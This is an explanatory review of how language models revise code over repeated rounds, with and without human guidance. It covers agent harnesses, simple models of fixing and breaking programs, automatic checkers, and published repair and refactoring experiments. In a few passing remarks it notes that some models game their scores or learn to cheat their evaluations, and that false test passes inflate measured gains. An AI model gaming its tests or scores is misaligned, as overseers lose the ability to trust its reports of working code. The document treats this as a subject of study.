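# Iterative code improvement by language models, with and without human guidance: the evidence

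## The two kinds of loop and what a revision round involves

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is source code, so the model can also write and edit software. The first coding assistants suggested a line or a function at a time, which a programmer accepted or ignored. Newer assistants work on whole projects. They edit files, run the code, check the result and edit again, sometimes hundreds of times for one request. A person can guide this process throughout, or start it and leave. Programmers and researchers disagree about how much the assistants can do without guidance, partly because they use the same words for different things.

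In a revision round, a model reads existing code and feedback, then produces a changed version. In a human-guided loop, a person supplies requirements, plans, corrections or approval during the rounds. In an unattended loop, no person takes part after the start.

### One round on a small function

Take a Python function that removes repeated entries from a list and leaves the rest in their original order:

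```python
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in result:
            result.append(x)
    return result
```

It works, but slowly, because it checks each new entry against everything it has kept so far. A list of 20,000 different numbers needs about 200 million comparisons (20,000 × 19,999 / 2). Suppose a programmer asks a model for a faster version and supplies a timing script and two tests. A test is a small program that calls the function with a known input and checks the answer. One test checks that `unique([3, 1, 3, 2])` returns `[3, 1, 2]`.

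The model reads the function, the request and the tests, and proposes a one-line replacement, `return list(set(items))`. A program runs the tests and the timing script and compares the results with the old version's. The new code is far faster, but a Python set doesn't preserve the order of its items, so the function returns `[1, 2, 3]`, a test fails, and the loop discards the change. In the next round the model also reads the failure message and proposes `return list(dict.fromkeys(items))`. A dictionary keeps its keys in the order they were added, so both tests pass. The time also drops, and the loop keeps this version as the starting point for round three.

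The original function also worked on a list of lists, but the new one stops with an error, because a Python dictionary cannot use a list as a key. Programmers call this a regression, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. The usual defence is to rerun all the old tests after every edit and keep the edit only if they still pass, but this catches only the regressions those tests cover. Researchers who want to know whether a loop has improved the code therefore grade it with hidden tests, which the model cannot see while it works. A hidden test with a list of lists would have exposed this error. Whether the error counts as a fault depends on the specification, the statement of what the software must do, and this example has no written specification.

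### Coding agents and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, towards a given goal. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop and gives the model its tools, memory and instructions.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message, which returns control to the user, or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. After a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, which may exceed what the model can take in at once,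 so the harness replaces a long history with a shorter summary. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some agents also let a user interrupt and add guidance, or approve each use of a particular tool.

Every coding agent has this inner cycle, and the loops that people argue about run around it. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, calls the outer layer a loop specification: a trigger that starts the agent, a goal, a check on the result, a stopping rule, and a memory on disk that survives from one run to the next. A person designs these parts once, and the agent can go through many rounds. Macedo insists that the stopping rule should list the ways a run can end, so that running out of budget is never mistaken for success.

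Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give the general form of an improvement step:

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ ; *Φ*ₖ)

Here *X* is the thing under revision, *Φ* is the feedback, and *I* is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In the example above, *X* is the function `unique`, and the improver never changes. Round three starts from better code but uses the same model and harness. A self-modifying agent is a coding agent that revises its own harness, so *X* is the harness code. Recursive self-improvement also requires each gain to make *I* better at producing the next one.

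### Three feedback signals

The easiest signal to get is the model's own opinion, because the model will give one on any subject without anyone having to write a test. But a model that overlooked lists of lists when it wrote its new `unique` may well overlook them again when it reviews the code.

An automatic score is a number or a pass/fail verdict that a program computes. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) uses the simplest form of it for self-repair, in which a model tries to fix its own failing program. Each round runs the failing code on a test, puts the failure message into a prompt, and asks the model again, until the code works or the attempts run out. The verdict does not depend on the model's own assessment of its work, but it covers only what someone chose to check.

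A person's comment can carry information that is not in the code or the tests. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) separates two reasons why a user comes back to an agent. The user may be reporting that the work so far fails to do what they asked, as in "it crashes on our data", or asking for something new, such as treating "Apple" and "apple" as the same entry. A sufficiently thorough test suite could have caught the crash, but no test of the old specification could have produced the new request.

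Liu and colleagues divide feedback in nearly the same way, into AI-facilitated, environment-grounded and human-steered. In practice these signals mix, and it takes care to tell which one is guiding the revisions. If a model writes the tests, for example, the verdict is automatic, but the model's opinion determined what to test. Macedo ranks checks from deterministic tests at the top, through rules and slower evidence from real use, down to a model acting as judge and finally a person's approval, and warns designers not to treat a model's judgement as a deterministic test. *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) describes a full form of the human-guided loop, in which the person who commissions an application confirms the requirement before work begins, tries out successive versions, comments on them, and alone approves the release. The system also contains agents that play the users and the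 owner. Simulated feedback of this kind needs the same caution as a model's judgement, and He and colleagues store it separately from what the real owner said.

### "Open-loop" and "unattended"

People in this debate often call an unattended loop "open-loop", but in control engineering the term describes a system that acts without measuring its own effect. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for its hour whatever the room's temperature, while a heater controlled by a thermostat is closed-loop. By that standard, an agent that runs tests after every edit and uses the results is closed-loop, even if no one is supervising it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes the codebase as the "plant" (the engineers' word for the thing under control), the model as the regulator, and the list of test passes and fails as the signal that feeds into the next edit.

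Published papers use "closed loop" and "open loop" inconsistently. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) applies "closed-loop" to a search in which people choose no trials once it has started. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, use "closed loop" for a system that generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Anderson (2026), in *The AI Codebase Maturity Model*, uses "open loop" for the opposite extreme, the stage where a person starts every interaction and reviews all the output. "Unattended loop" is the safer name because it rules out only human participation after the start and leaves open whether the loop has excellent feedback or none.

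The line between guided and unguided loops is not always clear. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, distinguishes people "in the loop", who correct what the agent produced, from people "on the loop", who change the harness so that the agent produces something better next time. If someone runs an agent overnight fifty times and rewrites its instructions every morning, each run is unattended, but the project has had a great deal of human guidance. It is therefore useful to check when a person last made a decision in any work reported as autonomous.

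The same model can work in either kind of loop, which makes a fair comparison possible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a designer intends the agent to operate without its user, and treats it as a design choice separate from capability.

### Five decisions inside "self-directed"

A system can direct itself in some respects and not in others. Five decisions matter for code:

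| Decision | In the example | Who usually makes it in an unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Make `unique` faster | A person |
| Writing the specification | Keep the order; accept lists of lists | A person |
| Building the measure | Two tests and a timing script | A person, sometimes with tests that a model drafted |
| Choosing the changes | Try a set, then a dictionary | The model |
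| Accepting the result | Keep a version that passes and runs faster | A program during the run, often a person before release |

Most runs that their designers call autonomous hand over only the last two. In autoresearch, for example, a person fixes the data and the metric before the agent edits the one file it can change (*Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, 2026). *Agentic-imodels* (2026) told its agent never to pause and ask whether it should continue, but the researchers had chosen both of its metrics. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and placed nearly all of them in the category where a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator and people audit the outcome. They sorted the papers largely by keyword rules, so the boundary is approximate, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

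Descriptions of working practice look similar. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), developers who work with autonomous agents define goals, constraints and permissions and review the final changes. At Anderson's top level, "fully autonomous", agents find problems, merge their own fixes and undo the bad ones, but people still set policy and direction and audit afterwards.

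On one view, a loop is much less "self-directed" when someone else chooses the measure, because a good measure is already a large part of the solution. Whoever chose to time `unique` on 20,000 entries, and to test the order, had determined most of what the model would go on to find. But professional programmers also get their goals and much of their specification from other people, and nobody concludes that they cannot improve code. It is more sensible to record who made each decision than to seek a single verdict on autonomy.

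### Four things people call improvement

Fixing failures is the easiest kind of improvement to recognise, because a specific error is gone. The work is finished, at least as far as the tests can show, when they all pass.

A loop that raises a measured quantity, such as speed or accuracy, has no natural end. It can keep making `unique` faster for as long as someone pays to run it, and the measure will not show what the function has lost in the process unless someone designed it to.

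Adding features without breaking existing ones is closer to what most programmers do every day. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* checks each stage of a project for the behaviour the user has just asked for and for the behaviour that earlier stages required. The second check grows with every stage, so an agent that passes several early stages can still fail a later one.

Code can also improve by becoming easier to maintain, meaning that the next editor, human or machine, can understand and change it. Morris separates external quality, which users experience, from internal quality, which matters because agents, like people, work faster in a well-structured codebase. The programmer Armin Ronacher worries that if every round of a loop adds another small defence against errors, the system will look more robust while becoming harder to understand.

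In the example, this could happen if a later round fixes the list-of-lists regression by trying the dictionary first and falling back to the old slow search if the dictionary raises an error. Every test would pass, but the function would now have two paths that future editors must keep in agreement, and a bug that the original six lines did not have. If the lists come from a generator, a Python object that hands out each entry only once, the failed dictionary attempt has already used up the first list, so the slow search can return a result without it.

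### The claim under test

The August 2026 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* defends a careful version of the common sceptical claim that nobody has yet demonstrated complex, self-directed code improvement. The essay accepts that agents revise code over many rounds, and that some make lasting changes to their own tools and instructions. But it finds no system that also makes its own evaluation stricter without learning to cheat it, since people "still set the objective and hide the real score".

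That is a much higher bar than the one set by some sceptics, who doubt that an unattended loop can do anything worthwhile on a large codebase. Their doubt concerns only the fourth and fifth decisions, so evidence refuting it would not affect the essay's position.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, set out the evidence needed for different claims about improvement loops. They distinguish the development signal, which guides the loop's choices, from an audit, which uses tasks that played no part in those choices and a grader that does not share the development judge's errors. Showing that the final product is better requires an audited gain over the starting version at an equal evaluation budget. Showing that gains accumulate requires audits of the intermediate versions, and showing that the result was not a fluke requires at least two full reruns. A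 claim that the improver itself got better requires a "swap test", in which the earlier and later improvers get the same starting system and budget, and the product of each is audited. A claim that improvement compounds requires a series of swap tests in which the advantage grows. A further control uses the same computing resources without the recursion, for example by making many separate attempts and picking the best.

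For code, the strongest evidence against the sceptical claim would be an unattended run that makes a long series of changes to a program with many interdependent parts. The resulting program would have to do better on hidden tests, keep its earlier behaviour and remain workable for the next editor. The run would count for more if the system had also written its own specification or built its own measure. Evidence for the claim would be gains that disappear on hidden tests, regressions that accumulate over the rounds, or successes that depended on a person's correction partway through. One well-audited success would be enough to refute "nobody has demonstrated it", though it would not show that such loops are reliable, while a failure would show only that one model in one harness could not do the task at the time.

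## Why repeated revision can improve, stall or make things worse

A revision round can repair a broken program or break a working one, so whether repeated revision helps depends on how often each happens.

### Fixing and breaking

Suppose a model revises a large collection of programs, of which a share *x* work. In each round it fixes a broken program with probability *p* and breaks a working one with probability *q*. The share that works after the next round is

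*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ(1 − *q*) + (1 − *x*ₜ)*p*

The first term counts the working programs that survive the round and the second counts the repairs. Start with 60 working programs out of 100, and let *p* = 0.30 and *q* = 0.05. The model breaks 3 programs and repairs 12, so 69% now work. The next two rounds bring the share to 75% and 79%. The gains shrink because there are fewer broken programs left to repair and more working ones to damage. The share settles where repairs and breakages cancel out, (1 − *x*)*p* = *xq*, which gives a limit of

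*p* / (*p* + *q*)

or about 86% here. Each round multiplies the distance to this limit by 1 − *p* − *q*, in this case 0.65. If *p* and *q* are both 0.10, the limit is 50%, and the same collection gets worse: 58%, 56%, 55%. The starting point makes no difference to the limit, so a collection that began at 10% would climb towards the same 50%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this equation with other symbols and tested it. They estimated *p* and *q* from one round of asking a model the same question again, then predicted its accuracy in the following rounds. Accuracy stayed close to the predicted curves over five rounds, in tests that drew on eight models and eight sets of tasks, one of them short programming problems. When they set one model's starting accuracy by hand, at values from 0% to 100%, it always converged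 on the same figure. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered that model's accuracy on school mathematics, which the theory explains as a rise in *q* because the question makes the model give up correct answers.

Suppose a share *x* of programs work, and a round of revision repairs a share *p* of the broken ones and breaks a share *q* of the working ones. The round helps only if it repairs more programs than it breaks, which means *p*/*q* must exceed *x*/(1 − *x*). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, and Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, arrived at this rule independently. When 75% of the programs work, *p* must be more than three times *q*, and at 95% it must be more than 19 times *q*. Reitich had Llama 3.2, an older open model, revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them, or 7.8%. If 95 out of 100 programs worked, revision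 at that breakage rate would break about seven, with only five to repair. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that this matters most for strong reasoning models, because they are usually right the first time.

Before-and-after totals don't show how often revision spoils correct answers or how often it repairs wrong ones. In an older experiment that Reitich reanalysed, GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. It may have spoiled eight correct answers and repaired none of its nine errors, or spoiled 17 and repaired all nine.

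The obvious remedy is to keep the old version and return to it when the new one is worse. In *CyberCorrect* (2026), almost 23% of naive retries made the output worse. Rollback, a check for alternating between versions, and a stopping rule together cut that to about 8%. How well rollback works depends on how good the checker is. If the checker caught every breakage, *q* would be zero and the limit would be 100% for any *p* above zero. With *p* = 0.30, a collection that started at 60% would then reach 99% after ten rounds.

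### Why rare good changes need an accurate score

Suppose a share *g* of the changes a model proposes are good. An automatic score lets through good changes with probability *s* and bad ones with probability *f*. Of everything the loop keeps, the good share is

*gs* / (*gs* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

If 30 of 1,000 proposals are good (*g* = 0.03), a loop with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05 keeps 27 good changes and about 48 of the 970 bad ones, so only 36% of what it keeps is good. With the same *s* and *f*, 95% of the kept changes would be good if half of the proposals were good. When only 3% of proposals are good, *f* has to fall to 0.001 before the good share of kept changes reaches 97%.

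The filter multiplies the odds that a change is good by *s*/*f*. At *g* = 0.03 the odds start at about 1 to 32, so *s*/*f* must exceed about 32 for most of the kept changes to be good. A low *s* is less harmful than a high *f*, because the loop can find another good change after wrongly rejecting one, though this takes more attempts.

Making more attempts doesn't get round the problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that makes *N* attempts and submits one at random from those its checker accepts. If *k* = *gs* + (1 − *g*)*f* is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt, the chance of submitting a good one is

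(*gs*/*k*) × (1 − (1 − *k*)ᴺ)

With the numbers above and *f* = 0.05, ten attempts give 19%, fifty give 35%, and no number of attempts gives more than 36%. If the system instead submits the attempt with the highest score, the long-run result depends on the share of the very top scorers that are good, which could be higher or lower than the share among all accepted attempts.

More judges may not help either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct whenever it raises the ratio of false to true acceptances. This happened with real judges on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

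The best-known evidence on code comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). The researchers let models retry short Python tasks until their programs passed the standard tests, then graded the programs with a much larger hidden suite. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the standard tests but fail the hidden ones, and several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. These false passes also became more common in later attempts, because the easy tasks were finished early and only hard ones remained. When the penalty for a false pass was set at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

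Those models are now obsolete, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it also applies to their successors. Better models raise the ceiling by raising *g*. They may also raise *f*. On three sets of programming tasks, Iyengar found that wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass the tests.

### When checking is easier than producing

Filtering a loop's own output helps only if the loop is better at telling good outputs from bad than at producing good ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference the generation-verification gap and defines it as the average quality of outputs after filtering minus the average quality before. For a pass/fail check on a single task, the gap is the good share from the filter formula minus *g*. It is 33 percentage points in the example with *f* = 0.05, and zero if the checker accepts good and bad changes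 equally often. Because a model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, the paper also uses a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement.

Song and colleagues measured the gap with the same model producing and checking the answers. On trivia questions it was below one point for every model, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything, even though a finished grid is far easier to check than to produce. One with 72 billion parameters went from 9% correct to about 26%, while the smaller ones could not check grids reliably.

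They then retrained models on their own filtered answers and repeated the process. Within two or three rounds, the gap nearly disappeared and the answers became less varied. Given many attempts at each question, the later versions solved fewer questions than the earlier ones. Retraining a model is different from revising a program, but a code loop can stall for a similar reason. Once it has removed every fault that its checker can detect, further checking reveals nothing more to fix.

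The size of the gap for code depends on what "better" means. Running a test or a timing script takes seconds, but no script can directly measure how easy the code will be for the next editor to change, and judging that may be nearly as hard as writing the code well. The theory therefore predicts that unattended loops will do best at fixing failed tests and making code faster, and worst at keeping it maintainable.

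Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own, because rereading adds no new information. They gave people and models the same questions twice, showing them an earlier answer the second time. On a multiple-choice mathematics task, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while five models stayed roughly level. But the people had no outside information either, so its absence can't fully explain why the models didn't improve. Rereading can also reveal something that was in the question all along, as when someone rechecks a sum. The result is better evidence of how those models reviewed their answers than of the limits of self-review.

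### Local optima, and scores that rise while quality falls

A loop that keeps a change only if the score goes up can never finish with a lower score than it started with. But it can get stuck at a local optimum, a version that no single edit improves even though a better version exists. For example, a reporting program might take 10 seconds to run and store its dates as text. Storing them as numbers would slow it to 11 seconds at first, because the rest of the program would have to convert them back. Changing the rest to use numbers too would bring it down to 6 seconds. A loop that tries one edit at a time rejects the first change, so it never gets to the second.

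How much can change in a single step depends on the model. A model that rewrites both parts of the program in the same round avoids this obstacle. A loop can also tolerate a temporary loss, keep several versions going or start again. These strategies all need more trials, and each trial is another chance for a bad change to be accepted.

The rule also protects only what the score measures, and the score is a proxy for correctness, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) notes. The loop described earlier kept 27 good changes and about 48 bad ones. If each good change adds one unit of real quality and each bad one removes a unit, the program ends up about 21 units worse, even though its score rose about 75 times in a row. This can happen without the model gaming its score, although some models do. The damage may extend beyond correctness. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs with false passes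 were also less readable, with poorer naming and commenting.

A rise in the score may itself be measurement error. If a timing script has a typical random error of 1%, the fastest-timed of 100 equally fast versions will look about 2.5% faster than it is, and the loop will keep it as an improvement. Timing that version again would expose most such cases.

### Where the assumptions fail

Both models assume that rounds are independent and that the rates stay fixed, but real tasks differ too much in difficulty for these assumptions to hold. Llama 3 8B solves an average problem from one mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because Llama almost never solves about a third of the problems.

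When some programs are harder to fix than others, *p* falls from round to round. Suppose a model has 100 broken programs. In each round it has a 60% chance of fixing each of 50 of them while they remain broken, no chance of fixing the other 50, and it never breaks a working program. On average, it fixes 30 programs in the first round, 12 of the remaining 70 in the second, and about 5 of the remaining 58 in the third. With *p* estimated at 0.30 from the first round, the formula predicts that nearly all the programs will eventually work, but 50 never will.

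Program repair fits this pattern much better than it fits the simple formula. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that a failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. In 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program ten times, so those rounds were hardly independent. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models have particular difficulty here because they make fewer calculation slips, so a larger share of their errors are in how they set up the problem, and these are harder to correct.

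Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates over several rounds, possibly because their models kept spoiling correct answers, which would have added new easy errors to fix. Reitich found that rates measured on one mixture of easy and hard problems poorly predicted the rates on another, so even a constant rate is specific to a set of tasks rather than a fixed property of the model.

The filter has a similar weakness, because good changes usually become rarer as a program improves. If *g* drops from 3% to 0.3%, the share of good changes among those accepted by a score with *f* = 0.001 falls from 97% to 73%, even though the score is no less accurate. A large program is rarely either fully working or fully broken, so it makes more sense to read *x* as the share of required behaviours that work, but one edit can break many of those at once.

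### What a person could change

A person who only accepts or rejects changes lowers *q* or *f* but does not change *p* or *g*, because the model still has to come up with every change itself. A person who explains a requirement or points to the cause of a bug raises *p* or *g*. The table starts from the failing loop above, with 60% of programs working. It assumes that the reviewer catches four out of five breakages and that the information raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.40.

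| Loop | *p* | *q* | After 1, 2 and 3 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No person | 0.10 | 0.10 | 58%, 56%, 55% | 50% |
| Person filters | 0.10 | 0.02 | 63%, 65%, 67% | 83% |
| Person adds information | 0.40 | 0.10 | 70%, 75%, 78% | 80% |
| Person does both | 0.40 | 0.02 | 75%, 83%, 88% | 95% |

Filtering and informing lead to similar limits here, but informing reaches them much sooner. The difference is larger when good changes are rare. With *g* = 0.03 and *f* = 0.05, a reviewer who catches nine in ten of the bad changes that got through raises the good share from 36% to 85%, but the loop still yields only 27 good changes per 1,000 proposals. Without a reviewer, information that raised *g* to 0.30 would yield 270 good changes per 1,000 proposals and a good share of 89%.

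Tao and colleagues tested something close to pure filtering by telling each model only whether its first answer was right. The models then kept at least 97% of their correct answers, but only the stronger models could use the feedback to correct wrong ones. Correction rates ranged from 17% to 41%, whereas ruling out the first answer and guessing among the other three options would have corrected 33%.

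Added information can also do harm. Llama 3.2 broke 100 of its 357 working programs when Reitich gave it extra material written by another model, compared with 28 without that material. A person's advice may be better than that material, but the result is a reason to measure *q* as well as *p* whenever someone adds guidance.

These models give a testable prediction. As automatic tests improve, a person who only filters should matter less, since the tests do the same job, but a person who supplies new requirements should remain useful however good the tests become.

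## Experiments on short programs revised many times

Most experiments on repeated revision use programs of a few dozen lines, because researchers can run thousands of them and grade every version. Some experiments give the model tests that show after each round whether the code works. Others only ask it to improve the code, leaving the choice of changes to the model.

### The first experiments, in 2023

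In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, up to four times. In one example, the model wrote a loop that added up the numbers from 1 to *n*, commented that the loop was slow, and replaced it with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Three OpenAI models sped up an average of 22.0% of a set of slow programs on the first try, and 27.0%, 27.9% and 28.8% after one, two and three rounds of criticism. Almost three quarters of the gain came from the first round.

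Specific criticism worked best. ChatGPT sped up 27.5% of the programs when the criticism pointed to a particular fault, 26.0% when it was general advice to make the code more efficient, and 24.8% with no criticism. Repeated revision hardly helped on school mathematics, because ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94% of the answers. The gain rose to more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong. The largest gains on code were in readability, where GPT-4's score rose from 27% to 56%. But GPT-4 also did the scoring, by estimating what share of the variables had suitable names, so the result depends on its own judgment and covers only part of readability.

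Each round of criticism uses extra model calls that could have gone to fresh, independent attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. A model wrote several programs for each problem, then explained and repaired those that failed the tests. The researchers compared its pass rate with that of an equal number of fresh attempts, counting each repair as an attempt. On 300 interview and competition problems, ten first attempts by GPT-4 with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh attempts. With two first attempts and ten repairs each, the rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh attempts. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from repair on the same problems.

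Starting from many different programs therefore worked better than repeatedly repairing a few, presumably because one of the many was likely to be nearly right. The models' weak point seemed to be diagnosing failures. When a stronger model explained what had gone wrong, the weaker models' repairs did better than both their unaided repairs and fresh attempts.

Olausson and colleagues then asked whether people could explain the failures better than GPT-4. They recruited 16 participants to write two explanations for each of 40 failing programs that GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 produced 25 repairs from each of these explanations, and 25 from each of two explanations of its own.

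| Problem level | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that passed, human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, and the participants' in 7. Only two of the participants' explanations contained blocks of code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution. In terms of the fix-and-break model, the participants raised the repair rate *p* by more than half.

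The experiment was small, covered a single round of repair and did not record how long the participants took, so it can't show whether their help was worth the effort. It also does not show that the better diagnosis had to come from a person. GPT-4's explanations had helped the weaker models in much the same way, and a later model might be able to help GPT-4 as the participants did.

### Repair against tests by newer models

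In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 a first attempt at each problem and four repair rounds, each time showing them the error message from the last failure. The main set of problems was HumanEval, a public collection of 164 short Python exercises. All seven models improved, including the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, which went from solving 67.1% of the problems to 76.8%. The first repair round added between 2.4 and 9.8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86.6% to 95.7% in that round, then gained only 0.6 points over the next three.

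Later rounds had fewer failing programs left to repair, but the repair rate fell too. Adding up Arimbur's counts for the seven models gives this:

| Repair round | Programs still failing | Repaired in this round | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

If each round had repaired 34% of what was left, about 43 programs would have been failing at the end. In fact 110 were.

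The models usually fix the easy errors first. For example, an undefined name produces an error message that includes the name, and the models eventually repaired about 77% of such errors. They repaired about 45% of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, because the message shows that the answer is wrong but not why. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* found that programs that were too slow were even harder to fix. Only about 20% of them passed more tests after the next revision, compared with about 35% of programs that gave wrong answers. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 passed more than 99.5% of the tests in each of ten rounds but never found an algorithm fast enough to pass the rest.

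Whether a model can repair a program depends more on the difficulty of the task than on the number of repair attempts. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* found that a failing program was much more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. The first repair produced 53% of the total gain. By then, the programs that would eventually recover already passed a share of their tests 46 percentage points higher than the others did. Repair in these experiments therefore mostly corrected slips on tasks that the model could already do.

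The study found that showing the model all its earlier failures did not improve results, and on competition problems it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 points. Runs that never recovered were also more likely to repeat one wrong program all ten times when the model had the full history. Perhaps seeing wrong programs makes the model more likely to write another like them.

### What the test-based experiments leave out

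Some of the early gain comes from fixing format problems rather than from better programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest total improvement on HumanEval, 17.1 points, but it started from an unusually low 73.2%. Arimbur attributes the low start to the model's written reasoning, which sometimes interfered with the script that extracted the code from its reply. In a small trial on 50 harder problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0% to 16%, and it scored zero at first partly because of the required input and output format. A second attempt fixes problems like these, but a better harness would have prevented many of them.

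The loop also stops once a program passes the tests, so a model never has the chance to break a working program, and the share of programs that pass can't fall with more revisions. The same tests are used for the error messages and the grade, so a program that passes them counts as repaired even if it has other faults. Models may also have seen HumanEval's exercises and solutions in training, which would inflate their first-attempt scores and could mean that repairs rely partly on recall.

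Arimbur repeated the comparison of repair with fresh attempts for four of the models. Two solved more problems with repair, one solved the same number, and Llama 3.1 8B solved fewer, at 76.8% with repair and 79.9% with five independent attempts. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% with repair and 90.9% without, a difference of four problems. That model's first-attempt score varied by three points between identical runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

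With Llama 3.3 70B, repair also appeared to use far fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), at 112,000 against 231,000 for independent attempts. However, the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, whereas the independent attempts seem to have continued to five on every problem. If they had also stopped at the first passing program, they would have needed fewer than 80,000 tokens, at about 280 per program. The 2023 question of whether repair beats independent attempts on an equal budget is therefore still unanswered for these models, at least on easy exercises.

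### Fixing bugs without tests

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) told two small models to find and fix the bugs in C++ programs of about 40 lines. People had submitted these programs to programming contests, and only some contained bugs. Each new version became the input for the next round. The researchers graded every version with hidden tests but gave the models no test results or earlier versions.

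When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and fixed one supposed bug at a time, it broke 29% of working versions and repaired 6% of broken ones per round. At those rates, by the fix-and-break formula, about 17% of the programs would work in the long run. When it started from correct programs but rewrote the whole file each time, it broke 17% and repaired 4%. The repair rate exceeded the break rate only when whole-file rewriting started from incorrect programs, with 10% repaired and 7% broken. These figures are for runs in which the model always chose its most likely output.

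Many loops never reached a final version because the model made a change, reversed it in a later round and then made it again. Some of these cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one. Such a run would never end if it were set to stop only when the model found no more bugs.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found a pattern that tracked whether the model classified a program as buggy. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, which left every correct program intact and every incorrect one unrepaired. Suppressing the pattern therefore reduced editing without making the model better at distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones.

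Both models are small, and a current coding agent would normally write and run some tests. But someone who repeatedly pastes code into a chatbot, asks it to find bugs and accepts each suggestion is repeating much the same process, because they do nothing that would stop the damage.

### Asking for more readable code

No test fails when code is hard to read. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to refactor 230 Java files for readability five times in a row. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. The files were 50 to 200 lines long and came from a public teaching collection that already followed good practice. The researchers also made a copy of each file with meaningless names and comments, and another with no comments.

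In the first round, GPT-5.1 left only 45% of the lines in the original files unchanged. That share rose to 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the next four rounds. Even in the fifth round, GPT-5.1 changed about one line in twelve, although the files had needed little work to begin with. The average file grew from 58 lines of code to more than 73, its number of methods (the named blocks that Java code is divided into) rose from about three to six, and comments within the code almost disappeared.

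Peitek and colleagues suggest that the model has an internal notion of an optimally readable version and moves towards it. The three variants ended with similar amounts of code and numbers of methods, which supports this idea, but the text of the files supports it less. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the original and comment-free versions began at 0.98 and ended at about 0.87, while pairs involving the meaningless version rose only from 0.85 to about 0.87. The model settled on a form for each file, but different starting points led to different forms.

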